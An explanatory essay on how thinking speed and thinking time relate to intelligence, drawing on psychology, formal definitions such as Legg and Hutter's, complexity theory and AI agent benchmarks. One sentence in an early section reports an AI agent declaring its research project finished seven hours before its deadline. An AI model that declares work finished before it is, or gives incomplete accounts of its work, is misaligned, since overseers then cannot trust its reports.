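# Thinking speed, thinking time and intelligence: what extra hours of thought buy

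## The question and the distinctions it needs

Psychologists study the relation between thinking time and intelligence through the speed-accuracy tradeoff, the tendency of quick decisions to be less accurate than slow ones. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) follows this tendency from insects through rodents to primates. Computer scientists study the relation in programs that return a better answer the longer they run. Philosophers and AI researchers came to it by asking what would follow if a mind like a human one ran on hardware much faster than a brain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave that debate much of its vocabulary in his book *Superintelligence*. He defines a speed superintelligence as one that can do all that a human mind can do, but much faster, and a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better in the quality of its thinking.

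Ordinary English often uses the same words for speed and intelligence, since "quick" and "slow" can also mean clever and stupid. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, compares thinking to baking, where a better baker may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes. A large part of the dispute is whether all of these improvements should have the same name when the product is thought.

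### Speed, time, steps and quality

Thinking speed is the number of elementary thinking steps that a mind performs per unit of clock time. Thinking time is the clock time that a mind has, or takes, before it answers or acts. Multiplying speed by time gives the number of steps, so a mind that performs a thousand steps a second for a minute performs sixty thousand. Quality of thinking is how much a mind achieves with a given number of steps, and it depends on the mind's methods, knowledge and memory.

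A pupil who sums the whole numbers from 1 to 100 by adding them one by one performs 99 additions. A pupil who notices that the numbers form fifty pairs, each adding up to 101, needs only one multiplication. Both get 5,050, and the pupil who adds one by one could even finish sooner by working fast enough, so speed can substitute for quality in this case. It is much less obvious that speed could make up for never having had the idea of a proof.

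Counting steps gives only a rough comparison between different kinds of mind, because what counts as an elementary step differs between a brain and a computer. The comparison is exact when a mind is compared with a faster copy of itself, and most arguments about speed require only that case.

The time a mind has can also differ greatly from the time it uses. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an AI agent that declared its research project finished seven hours before the deadline. Another agent tried and rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours and then never revised its approach, with 110 hours still left on the original deadline. Psychologists find the same difference in test data. Success rates rise toward a limit as the available time grows, but *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests* calls it "a quite different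 question" whether they rise with the time a person chooses to spend. People also spend a long time on items they cannot do.

### When speed and time are interchangeable

Imagine a mathematician in a sealed room who never tires or forgets, receives no messages, and has no deadline. Her only output is a proof at the end. If she thinks twice as fast for half as long, she goes through the same steps in the same order and comes out with the same proof. Only the product of speed and time matters to the result, so a tenfold gain in one is worth exactly a tenfold gain in the other. (For real people the equivalence is already rough, because ten hours bring fatigue and forgetting that one hour at ten times the speed might not.)

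In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Hutter (2012) extends the point to a thinker interacting with its environment. If both speed up at the same rate, only the pace of their interaction changes, and if no external clock measures absolute time, there is no net effect.

A deadline breaks the equivalence, because once the clock time is fixed, the only way to get more steps is to perform them faster. Surroundings that change at their own pace break it more thoroughly, because an answer can become outdated while the thinker is still working it out. In *Fast Thinking*, the philosopher Dennett (1987) called speed "of the essence" for intelligence on these grounds, but immediately added that only relative speed counts. In a universe whose important events unfolded a hundred times more slowly, a mind could slow down a hundredfold and lose nothing. Dennett also imagined two machines running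 the same program, one of them about a million times slower and perhaps made of beer cans and string. Although both compute the same function, only the fast one can steer a body through the real world.

A recent experiment comes close to Dennett's slowed-down universe. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything-RT*, built 100 small video games whose clocks they could slow or stop, and had GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, play them from screenshots. The model and the games stayed the same throughout. On its highest tested reasoning setting, the model passed 9% of the games at normal speed, 17% with the clock running four times slower, 48% at sixteen times slower, 57% at sixty-four times slower, and 75% with the game frozen during each decision. More reasoning helped only when the model had time to use it. On a low reasoning setting, it passed 8% at normal speed, almost the same as on the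 highest setting, but only 58% with the game frozen. The gap between 57% and 75% suggests that some tasks stay hard as long as the scene moves at all, so even a very large gain in relative speed is not quite equivalent to stopping the clock.

That design changes how much time the model has, but it cannot separate a model that thinks at length from one that runs on slow hardware. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) solves this by basing the delay on the number of reasoning steps instead of the seconds they take. A language model writes its reasoning in tokens, short pieces of text, and under the paper's "Token Clock" the simulated world advances by $\Delta t = n/\kappa$ seconds when the model generates $n$ tokens before acting. The paper sets $\kappa$ to 64 tokens per second, so 640 tokens of thought delay the action by ten seconds on any hardware. With the world paused, all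 six models tested did better with more reasoning. On the Token Clock, more reasoning lowered the success rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 44% to 30% and raised that of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, from 24% to 36%. So even without differences in hardware speed, the delay from extra steps can outweigh their benefit, and the balance differs between models.

Hutter points out another difference between speed and time. If a thinker speeds up but the world does not, the thinker can reflect more on each observation but gets fewer observations per step of thought. Ten hours at normal speed include ten hours of replies, experiments and news, while one hour at ten times the speed includes only one. This makes no difference to the mathematician in the sealed room, but it could make nearly all the difference to a doctor waiting for a test result.

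### Three questions in one

The question "Is a mind that thinks faster, or longer, more intelligent?" contains at least three separate questions, and people who seem to disagree are often answering different ones.

One question is whether capability belongs to a mind alone or only to a mind together with a time budget. If a mind fails a test when given one hour but passes when given ten, it is unclear what single grade it should get. Some formal measures of intelligence take time into account, and others do not.

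Another question is whether a faster mind is therefore more intelligent. Hutter asks whether the faster of two programs is more intelligent if both give the same outputs for the same inputs. He is reluctant to say yes, and remarks that humans are more intelligent than dogs, not faster. The same intuition lies behind the writer Vernor Vinge's sped-up dog. Dennett, by contrast, thought one might reasonably call the fast machine "literally a mind" and deny that its slow twin is one. The disagreement is partly about words, since Hutter's question holds the outputs fixed, while Dennett was asking what a system can do in a world that moves at its own pace. But it is not only verbal, because Hutter also grants that a faster agent tends to make more intelligent decisions in real time, and that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw.

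The remaining question, how much one more hour of thought helps, is empirical. The answer depends on the mind, the task and how long the mind has already worked on it. Someone could hold that speed is not part of the meaning of "intelligence" and still expect the extra hour to help a great deal.

### The performance curve and its ceiling

A performance curve plots a mind's success rate on a set of tasks against the thinking time or computation it receives. The ceiling is the success rate that the curve approaches but does not pass, however much time is added. Computer scientists use a similar curve for programs that can be interrupted at any moment and still give their best answer so far. *Any Time Probabilistic Reasoning for Sensor Validation* (2013) uses the term "performance profile" for the quality of such a program's output as a function of computation time.

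An example with invented numbers shows why the curve matters. Mind A solves 60% of a set of problems in one hour and 65% in ten, while Mind B solves 20% in one hour and 80% in ten. A leads by 40 percentage points at one hour, but B leads by 15 at ten. Both rankings are correct, and no fact about the two minds alone determines which time limit is the right one for comparing them.

If B now runs ten times faster, it performs in one clock hour the steps that used to take ten hours, and it solves 80% of the problems against A's 60%. B has not learned anything. It reaches its limit sooner, but it still cannot solve any problem that it could never solve at its old speed.

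The algebra is short. In *The structure-sensitivity of memory access*, a study of how well readers of Mandarin tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones at different moments, accuracy follows the curve

$$P(t) = \lambda\left(1 - e^{-\beta(t-\delta)}\right) \quad \text{for } t > \delta, \text{ and } 0 \text{ before that.}$$

Here $\delta$ is the initial delay during which people do no better than chance, $\beta$ is the rate at which accuracy then rises, and $\lambda$ is the ceiling. Making a mind $k$ times faster means putting $kt$ in place of $t$. The delay shrinks to $\delta/k$, the rate grows to $k\beta$, and $\lambda$ stays where it was. If the toy minds follow this curve with no initial delay, their four scores fix the rest:

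| Toy mind | After 1 clock hour | After 10 clock hours | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 65% | about 65% |
| B | 20% | 80% | about 86% |
| B, ten times faster | 80% | about 86% | about 86% |
| A, ten times faster | 65% | about 65% | about 65% |

On these assumptions the original curves cross after a little more than five hours. No speed whatever would bring A to 80%.

There are two ways to read such a graph, and they can give quite different impressions. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020) distinguishes fixing the budget and comparing quality from fixing the quality and comparing the time needed to reach it. To reach 60%, A needs one hour and B about four and a half, so A sounds like a faster version of B. But A never reaches 80%, while B gets there in ten hours. "Ten times faster" therefore has a clear meaning only for targets below both ceilings.

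Crossings of this kind also occur outside toy examples. In *ScienceIDE*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents an hour on each of 85 tasks, which involved repairing or rebuilding scientific simulation code. After ten minutes, Astra had solved 49.6% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had solved 25.9%. Fable drew ahead at about 31 minutes, and by the end of the hour it had solved 67.1% to Astra's 63.1%. The final gap is weak evidence about which agent is better, because Fable had only one attempt at each task. Some of the early gap may come from the speed of the companies' servers. The earlier scores were also calculated from finishing times in the one-hour runs, and an agent that knew it had only ten minutes might have worked differently.

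The time budget can change which tasks a mind does best, as well as which mind does best. *AutoDataBench* (2026), a test of agents that write data for training other models, reran the model Kimi K3 with 180 minutes instead of 45. The model's overall score rose from 0.184 to 0.541, though the two sets of runs also differed in some other ways. At 45 minutes the agent did best on AutomationBench, a group of office-automation tasks, scoring 0.31 against 0.18 on a group of scientific tasks. At 180 minutes it did best on the scientific tasks, scoring 0.62 against 0.56 on AutomationBench.

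An apparent ceiling may be only a flat stretch before another rise, so an hour of data cannot show where a curve will be after a year. A ceiling also depends on a mind's tools, memory and methods, so a mind that learns while it works may exceed its earlier ceiling. Hutter notes that some algorithms become optimal with unlimited computation in simple, well-defined search and planning problems, but that in more realistic settings, usually ones that involve learning, they level off short of the best possible result.

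### Serial steps and parallel work

Serial steps have to come one after another because each needs the result of the one before. Many processors, copies or people can do parallel work at the same time. A cook has to mix a cake before baking it and bake it before icing it, so ten cooks cannot make one cake in a tenth of the time. In ten kitchens, however, they can make ten cakes in the time of one. A single cook whose hands and oven both worked ten times faster could make one cake in a tenth of the time, or ten cakes in the time one normally takes.

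That asymmetry explains why a faster mind differs from a larger group of minds even when both perform the same total number of steps. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group, since it can do the group's tasks one after another and doesn't need to communicate with other members. The notes include one possible exception, the variety of knowledge and approaches in a group, but add that a single fast system could also vary its approach over time.

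It is harder to tell which problems consist of long serial chains than the cake example suggests. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that predicting the motion of many interacting bodies, making sequences of decisions and answering mathematical questions are inherently serial. It also acknowledges that a shortcut may exist for most cases that occur in practice, and that an approximate answer found in parallel may be good enough.

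### What each kind of evidence can settle

Formal definitions can show what follows from a given meaning of "intelligence", including whether speed counts at all, but not whether that meaning is the right one. The theory of computation can prove that certain problems need many steps, though the proofs usually cover only the worst case. Thought experiments about very fast or long-lived minds test whether a definition still seems right at the extremes, but they don't provide measurements. Decision theory supplies a rule for when to stop thinking, based on the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in a decision from further thought minus the value of the time and other resources that thought uses. The rule is reliable only if the thinker can estimate that improvement well.

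Studies of people yield real performance curves, but mostly over short periods, and experimenters cannot make a person think ten times faster. Chess and similar games provide data on thinking time and the quality of each move, but only for a narrow kind of problem. Language models offer the cleanest test of what extra thinking does, at least for minds of that type, because researchers can vary the number of steps without changing the model. With AI agents that work for hours or days, results also depend on tools, accumulated mistakes and decisions about when to stop. Field data on science and software come closest to the practical question of whether faster thinking would speed up discovery, but so many things change at once that the effect of thinking speed is hard to isolate.

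## Formal definitions of intelligence, with and without a clock

Researchers who study general AI often start from a formal definition of intelligence that leaves out thinking time. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) condenses existing definitions of human intelligence into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expresses each part of that phrase mathematically.

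In their framework an agent and an environment take turns. In each cycle the environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent answers with an action. The agent's universal intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
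- $\mu$ is an environment, a similar rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer.
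- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight in the sum, which halves with every extra bit of description.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has about one in a million. Specialized programs therefore score badly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does extremely well in one fairly complex environment and poorly in the simple ones that carry most of the weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation.

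Time enters this formula only as a count of cycles. In one of their examples, the environment pays $2^{-k}$ in cycle $k$ whenever the agent has just switched between "up" and "down". The payments halve each cycle, so an agent that needs ten cycles to notice the pattern has only about a thousandth of the reward left to collect. The measure favours agents that learn from little data, but how long they take over each action makes no difference, because the environment waits for each action.

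In this framework, an agent is just its rule $\pi$ for turning histories into actions, so two programs that follow the same rule are the same agent and get the same score, even if one answers in a second and the other in a century. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber point out in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) that this holds even if one program needs infinitely more computation and so would never act in practice. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment it might be in and every possible future.

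### Why Legg and Hutter leave resources out

Several definitions in Legg and Hutter's survey mention resources. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. The AI researcher Pei Wang defined it as the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources.

Legg and Hutter call adding computational limits to a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if such limits are unavoidable, every real agent already faces them and the definition need not mention them. If the limits are avoidable, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful way of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that nobody would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller.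 They consider efficiency, the intelligence achieved per unit of computation, a key goal for AI research, but separate from intelligence.

The claim that a speed requirement is "superfluous" fits their informal definition better than their formula. A slow agent in ordinary surroundings misses opportunities and so succeeds less, even if the definition doesn't mention speed. But in the formula, the environment does not change until the agent acts, so slowness does not lower the agent's score.

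The same formula can take thinking time into account if each cycle stands for a fixed stretch of time, say a tenth of a second, and "no action yet" counts as an action. A program that answers after three cycles and one that gives the same answer after thirty then follow different rules, and in an environment that rewards only answers given within ten cycles, only the faster program earns anything. Schaul and colleagues recommend this kind of arrangement for practical tests. The formula works whether or not a delay counts as behaviour, but that choice determines whether two programs that differ only in speed are treated as identical.

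### Faster agents, faster worlds and the best possible play

Hutter returned to the subject in 2012 and considered both a faster agent in an unchanged world and an unchanged agent in a faster world. Speeding up only the environment is equivalent to slowing down the agent, but it does not necessarily make the agent's decisions worse. In his example, a worker with very slow colleagues would get more done and decide with more information if they replied faster, provided the worker could still process it all.

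Hutter expects the gains from speeding up either the environment or the agent to run out. An agent with limited computing power can process only a limited amount of information. He is less sure that there is a limit to what an agent can do with limited information by thinking about it for longer.

$\Upsilon$ has a maximum, so intelligence in this sense has an upper bound. Hutter illustrates the bound with imaginary worlds that contain only one game. In a world of tic-tac-toe, the optimal strategy is easy to learn, and more speed cannot improve on it. Chess also has an optimal strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game, but this is infeasible in practice, so a chess program can keep getting closer to the bound without reaching it.

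The apparent size of such an improvement depends on the scale. If optimal play scores 1, moving from 0.99 to 0.999 is a tiny step. Converting each score $I$ to $1/(1-I)$ turns the same step into a rise from 100 to 1,000. Both scales rank all players in the same order. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, but adds that a tiny advantage could be decisive between close rivals.

Minds at the bound could differ only in speed and in the information they had. Hutter suggests that if humans were close to the bound, they could record a much faster society, replay the recording in slow motion and understand it. He doubts that humans are that close. The replay is still useful for distinguishing speed from quality, because slowing down a recording removes an advantage in speed but not one in quality.

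A chess program that searches until its time runs out shows why speed and intelligence are hard to separate. On faster hardware, the same code looks further ahead and chooses different moves, so under $\Upsilon$ it is a different agent with a different score. Extra speed changes $\Upsilon$ if the program uses the saved time to find a better answer, but not if it only gives the same answer sooner.

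### Definitions that count the agent's time

Under Wang's definition, intelligence is how well a mind adapts when its resources are insufficient. Taken literally, this excludes AIXI, which has unlimited computation. It also does not favour fast minds as such, since running ten times faster only gives a mind more resources.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, wanted a test that people could administer in practice. It had to suit any biological or artificial system, from very slow to very fast. It also had to be an "anytime" test, which the examiner could stop at any moment and still get an approximate score, with more accuracy the longer the test ran. They proposed four versions, which differ in whether they include time and whether they can be interrupted.

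*On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) describes a test that begins with very simple environments and very fast interaction, then slows down if the examinee does badly. Starting fast lets the test find a suitable pace in a finite time. The result describes the levels of complexity and speed the examinee can reach.

A fast examinee has another advantage here, because the environments react immediately. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests*, a 2011 study of an early version of the test, notes that an agent with more physical time can collect more observations, for example by moving at random very quickly at first, and then use what it has learned. By contrast, Hutter's fast agent in an unchanged world could think more but got no more data.

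Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also distinguish the time an examinee has to answer from the time the information stays visible. The chimpanzee Ayumu could note the positions of the numbers 1 to 9 after seeing them for 60 milliseconds, while many humans struggle to register even one number in that time. If speed is not part of the ability under test, they propose searching for the conditions that suit the examinee best:

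$$U(\pi) = \max_{c}\ \lim_{d \to \infty} S(\pi, c, d).$$

Here $S$ is the examinee's score on a chosen set of tasks, $c$ is one combination of pace and sensory resolution, and $d$ is the duration of the test. Needing a slow pace does not lower an examinee's $U$, which comes close to measuring the maximum of the examinee's performance curve.

On an early prototype of the test, humans did not clearly outperform standard learning algorithms. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo took this as a sign that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly. The possible reasons they mention include that its patterns were simple and that it did not adapt to the examinee as the original proposal required.

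A seemingly simpler approach is to let the agent take as long as it likes and then adjust its reward for the resources it used. Schaul and colleagues reject this because of "hyperactive" agents, which act randomly but extremely fast. If a careful agent earns a reward of 0.9 in ten seconds and a random one earns 0.1 in a hundredth of a second, the random agent earns 10 per second, compared with 0.09 for the careful one.

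They give the agent a fixed time budget $T$ instead. The agent can spend part of it learning, with no reward at stake, and chooses when to switch irreversibly to the evaluation phase. Its score is its average reward over the episodes it then completes, so rushing through more episodes does not by itself raise the score. An agent that never switches scores zero.

Schaul and colleagues want the unit of $T$ to be as independent of hardware as possible, and suggest counting the processor instructions that the agent executes. A copy of the same program on a chip ten times faster then gets the same number of instructions, and the same score if the environment's timing uses that unit too. The score therefore depends on the quality of thinking, whereas with a budget in seconds it would also depend on thinking speed.

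To avoid relying on a single budget, Schaul and colleagues describe a scheme that tests about half of the environments with a starting budget, a quarter with twice that budget, an eighth with four times, and so on. The starting budget can still decide which mind scores higher. In the earlier invented example, mind A leads after one hour and mind B has the higher ceiling. If their success rates are used as the reward, a starting budget of one hour gives A about 62% and B about 36%. A starting budget of eight hours gives A 65% and B about 81%.

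A measure can also include speed as one ability among many. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) assigns it 10% of the total score, so a system can lose at most 10 percentage points for being slow.

### Counting the environment's time

Some measures include running time without charging the agent for it. Their purpose is to get around a problem with $K$, which no program can compute exactly for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest replacing it with the computer scientist Leonid Levin's complexity measure Kt, or with Schmidhuber's speed prior, which gives greater weight to environments that a computer can simulate quickly. Both take account of how long a program runs as well as how long its code is. The version that Schaul and colleagues use is

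$$K(\mu) = l(\mu) + \log \tau(\mu),$$

where $l(\mu)$ is the length of the environment's description and $\tau(\mu)$ is the computation time the environment is expected to need for one episode. With logarithms to base 2, an environment with a 100-bit description that runs for about a million steps has a complexity of about 120 bits. Doubling its running time adds one bit and halves its weight. Legg and Hutter think this makes intuitive sense, because people would not usually call a very short algorithm simple if it took an enormous time to run.

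The C-test, a set of letter puzzles that Hernández-Orallo developed, uses Kt to grade difficulty. The series a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a complexity of 9. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which continues with g, has a complexity of 12. A puzzle's grade is the same whether a person solves it in two seconds or two minutes.

Weighting environments by running time can change which agent scores higher, because environments that a modest computer can predict then count for more. But it does not penalise delay, so an agent can think for a century before each move without lowering its score, as long as the environment does not change until the agent moves.

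### The giant lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a gigantic table. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, points out that people judge each other to be conscious after a short interaction. He generously puts the upper limit on what two people would exchange before one was convinced at $10^{20}$ bits. A table listing every possible conversation up to that length, along with what a particular person would say next in each, would be finite, and its replies would be the same as the person's.

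If behaviour is all that counts, the table is as intelligent in conversation as the person. Legg and Hutter accept this kind of result. They do not care whether a machine that can solve a huge range of problems uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. Under their formula, a finite table that covers enough cycles can come as close as one likes to any agent's score, including AIXI's, because the rewards in each environment never add up to more than 1 and those still to come eventually become negligible.

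Penalizing the agent for time does not exclude the lookup table. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) points out that looking up an entry takes constant time in the usual way of counting, while the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible conversations. At 300 bits, fewer than forty characters of ordinary computer text, there are more possible conversations than atoms in the observable universe. If the time limit is counted in instructions, the table does at least as well as the thinker it copies, and better wherever the thinker runs out of time. A limit in real seconds would exclude the table, because a signal would take billions of years to cross a table larger than the observable universe.

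When Kt and the speed prior apply only to the environments, they do not exclude the table either. A penalty on memory or program length does exclude it. Legg and Hutter mention Dowe's proposal to extend the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, by requiring the machine to have a compressed representation of its subject.

Applying Levin's formula to the agent would have a similar effect, penalising size heavily but slowness very little. A program that ran for a billion years at a trillion steps per second would perform about $3 \times 10^{28}$ steps, and the logarithm of that number would add only about 95 bits to its complexity. The table's length would add an astronomical number of bits.

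The multiplication tables taught in school are a smaller example. A pupil who has memorised them answers quickly because she doesn't have to calculate. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) extends the example to someone who has memorised every product of two- and three-digit numbers. In both cases somebody did the calculation earlier, and timing the answer from when the question is asked leaves out that work. Aaronson credits Gil Kalai with the related suggestion that an efficient program for passing the Turing test might exist but require exponential resources to find.

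Aaronson uses the table mainly to rebut the claim that no computer could ever pass the Turing test. Since the table would pass, a sceptic has to argue instead that every successful program needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for that, and little hope of proving it with current mathematics even if it were true.

Aaronson also discusses a reply to the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a program could pass the test without understanding anything. According to the reply, people imagine a crude program, such as a giant table, which would not understand anything. But a compact, efficient program would need representations of concepts and abilities to learn and reason, because nothing else would explain how it did so much with so little. Aaronson finds this "extremely interesting" but is reluctant to conclude from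 a program's efficiency that it is sentient or intelligent.

If the reply is right, Legg and Hutter are wrong to leave resources out of the definition, but that would still not make a faster mind more intelligent. The reply depends on how a program's resource needs grow as conversations get longer, and running the same program ten times faster does not change that growth. The reply excludes the table even though the table answers in very few steps.

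### Where definitions stop

A definition can settle how people use a word, and it can make results comparable by fixing the test conditions. Two laboratories could rank the same programs differently because one sets a limit in seconds and the other in instructions. If both state their limits, readers can see that the rankings don't contradict each other.

Let $\pi_t$ be the behaviour of a program that can perform $t$ steps before each action. Plotting $\Upsilon(\pi_t)$ against $t$ gives a performance curve, which shows how the program's score changes with extra thinking time. The curve can never rise above AIXI's score, but the definition does not determine whether it rises steeply, levels off early or even falls because the program replaces good answers with worse ones. If the environment is tic-tac-toe, a program that searches every line of play reaches the top score after examining at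 most 362,880 sequences of moves. In chess, the same method could go on using extra steps for longer than any real computer could supply them.

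## What more steps can compute, and when parallel work can replace them

A full search of chess needs far more steps than a full search of tic-tac-toe. Researchers in the theory of computation study such differences in general. They distinguish the problems a machine could solve with unlimited time from those it can solve in the time it has.

Every ordinary laptop is a universal computer, meaning that it can run any program that another computer can, given enough time and memory. A slow universal computer can therefore compute everything that a fast one can. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop, and his proof applies to computers of any speed.

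Memory also limits what extra time can add. A machine with $m$ bits of memory, no randomness and no new input has only $2^m$ possible states, and once it returns to an earlier state it repeats itself forever. With 20 bits, it starts repeating within about a million steps, and more time after that cannot improve its answers. A laptop has so many bits that it will never run long enough to get near this limit.

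### What a thousandfold speed-up buys

How much a faster machine helps depends on how quickly the number of steps a method needs grows with the size $n$ of the problem. If the method needs $2^n$ steps, each extra unit of size doubles the work, so a machine 1,000 times faster can handle only $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ more units. If the method needs $n^3$ steps, the faster machine can handle problems $\sqrt[3]{1000} = 10$ times as large. The table assumes that the original machine can handle problems up to size 50.

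| Steps the method needs | Largest problem before | Largest problem at 1,000 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ | 50 | 50,000 |
| $n^2$ | 50 | about 1,580 |
| $n^3$ | 50 | 500 |
| $2^n$ | 50 | about 60 |
| $n!$ | 50 | 51 |

Running the old machine a thousand times longer has the same effect, and turns an hour's work into six weeks.

A better method can save more time than any realistic speed-up. Suppose someone wants to know whether some of sixty weights add up exactly to a given total. Trying every selection takes $2^{60}$ trials, about a billion billion. A better method is to divide the weights into two groups of thirty, list the roughly one billion possible sums of each group, sort both lists, and look for a pair of sums that gives the total. This takes fewer than a hundred billion steps, though it needs enough memory for the lists. Someone trying every selection would have to work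 more than ten million times faster to finish as quickly, and the gap widens with every added weight.

### Amdahl's law

Adding workers is another way to get more steps per hour, but it helps only with work that the workers can share. Let $p$ be the share of a job, measured by the time one worker needs, that $N$ workers can divide evenly among themselves. The remaining share, $1-p$, consists of serial steps. If one worker needs one unit of time, $N$ workers need $(1-p) + p/N$, so they finish faster by a factor of

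$$S(N) = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}.$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl. For a job that takes one worker 1,000 hours, a tenth of it serial, the times are:

| Who does the job | Serial part | Parallel part | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 worker | 100 hours | 900 hours | 1,000 hours | 1 |
| 10 workers | 100 hours | 90 hours | 190 hours | 5.3 |
| 1,000 workers | 100 hours | 0.9 hours | 100.9 hours | 9.9 |
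| 1 worker, 1,000 times faster | 0.1 hours | 0.9 hours | 1 hour | 1,000 |

Even a million workers would need the 100 hours, because they cannot divide the serial part among themselves. Even a small serial share greatly limits the speedup. If 1% of the job is serial, 1,000 workers finish it 91 times as fast as one worker, and if 0.1% is serial, they finish it only 500 times as fast.

A common rule of thumb is that a tenth of a computer program's work is serial. *Parallel Optimization* (2026) attributes this share to reading and writing data, setting up the program, and serial bottlenecks in the algorithm. The book adds that a parallel algorithm sometimes takes a more efficient path to the solution than the serial one, but that programmers can often use what they learn from it to improve the serial version.

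The fast worker gains the full factor of 1,000 only if every part of the job speeds up. If a tenth of the job is waiting for an experiment, the same formula limits the gain to a factor of ten.

Extra workers help more when the job can grow. In one hour, a single worker spends six minutes on the serial part and 54 minutes on the rest. With a thousand workers, the serial part still takes six minutes, but they can then do 900 hours of work in the remaining 54. This helps a great deal in testing a million chemical compounds, but much less in a long derivation where each line depends on the one above.

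*How Numerical Errors Scale with Hardware* (2026) also fixes the time and asks how accurate a calculation can become. It assumes that extra processors reduce the error by roughly the same factor as they reduce the running time, which gives

$$\text{error}_{\text{parallel}} \approx \left(\lambda_s + \frac{\lambda_p}{P}\right)\text{error}_{\text{serial}},$$

where $\lambda_s$ and $\lambda_p$ are the serial and parallel shares and $P$ is the number of processors. If a tenth of the work is serial, processors alone can reduce the error to about a tenth of its original size. Only more computing time can reduce it further.

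### Problems without a parallel shortcut

Amdahl's law takes the serial share as given, but that share often depends on the method. Adding up a million numbers one at a time takes 999,999 steps in a row. With enough helpers, the same sum takes 20 rounds, because they can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. It is hard to determine whether there are problems that can't be rearranged in this way.

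Computer scientists study this question with circuits, networks of simple gates that each turn some input bits into one output bit. The number of gates measures the total work, and the depth, the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, measures the serial steps. The class P contains the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length $n$, such as $n^3$. The class TC contains the problems circuits can solve with a similarly limited number of gates and a depth that grows no faster than some fixed power of $\log n$. For an input of a million bits, $\log_2 n$ is about 20 and its square is about 400, so such a circuit can be very wide but must be shallow.

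*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* calls a problem parallel if it belongs to TC and inherently serial if it does not. It hypothesizes that progress on many important machine learning tasks, including reasoning and decision-making, requires more serial steps, not just more parallel computation.

The paper's opening example is Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many blanks independently. In a hard one, the blanks depend on each other, so the solver has to follow a long chain of deductions. Many easy puzzles may take the same total work as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones. The processors could instead guess complete solutions and check them all at once, but a puzzle with 50 blanks has $9^{50}$ possible fillings, about $5 \times 10^{47}$. Parallel work can often replace serial steps if the number of processors is allowed to grow exponentially, which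 the paper rules out as impractical. The example does not prove the idea, because complexity classes describe how the required computing resources grow with problem size, and an ordinary Sudoku grid has a fixed size.

A more exact example is Rule 110, a recipe for updating a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. A cell holding 0 takes the value of its right-hand neighbour, and a cell holding 1 stays at 1 unless both neighbours are also 1. All cells update at once, and the problem is to predict one cell after $N$ updates. If every cell just copied its right-hand neighbour, we could skip the updates and look up the starting value of the cell $N$ places to the right. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for Rule 110 that works for every starting row.

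There is also reason to doubt that a general shortcut for predicting Rule 110 exists. With a suitable starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so such a shortcut would give a shallow parallel method for every problem in P. Computer scientists call problems in P with this property P-complete. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* makes a similar argument about physics, because idealised billiard balls bouncing off each other and off walls can also carry out any computation.

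These arguments assume that TC is smaller than P. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it, and the paper acknowledges that its distinction between serial and parallel problems would collapse if the assumption were false. Mathematicians are a long way from a proof. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that nobody has even ruled out that P equals TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits can solve with a depth that does not grow with the input.

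The term "inherently serial" also covers problems that many parallel workers may solve much faster than one worker could. A problem that needed $\sqrt{n}$ rounds of parallel work would fall outside TC, and so count as inherently serial, because $\sqrt{n}$ eventually outgrows every power of $\log n$. Yet if the serial method took a million steps for $n = 1{,}000{,}000$, parallel workers could finish in a thousand rounds.

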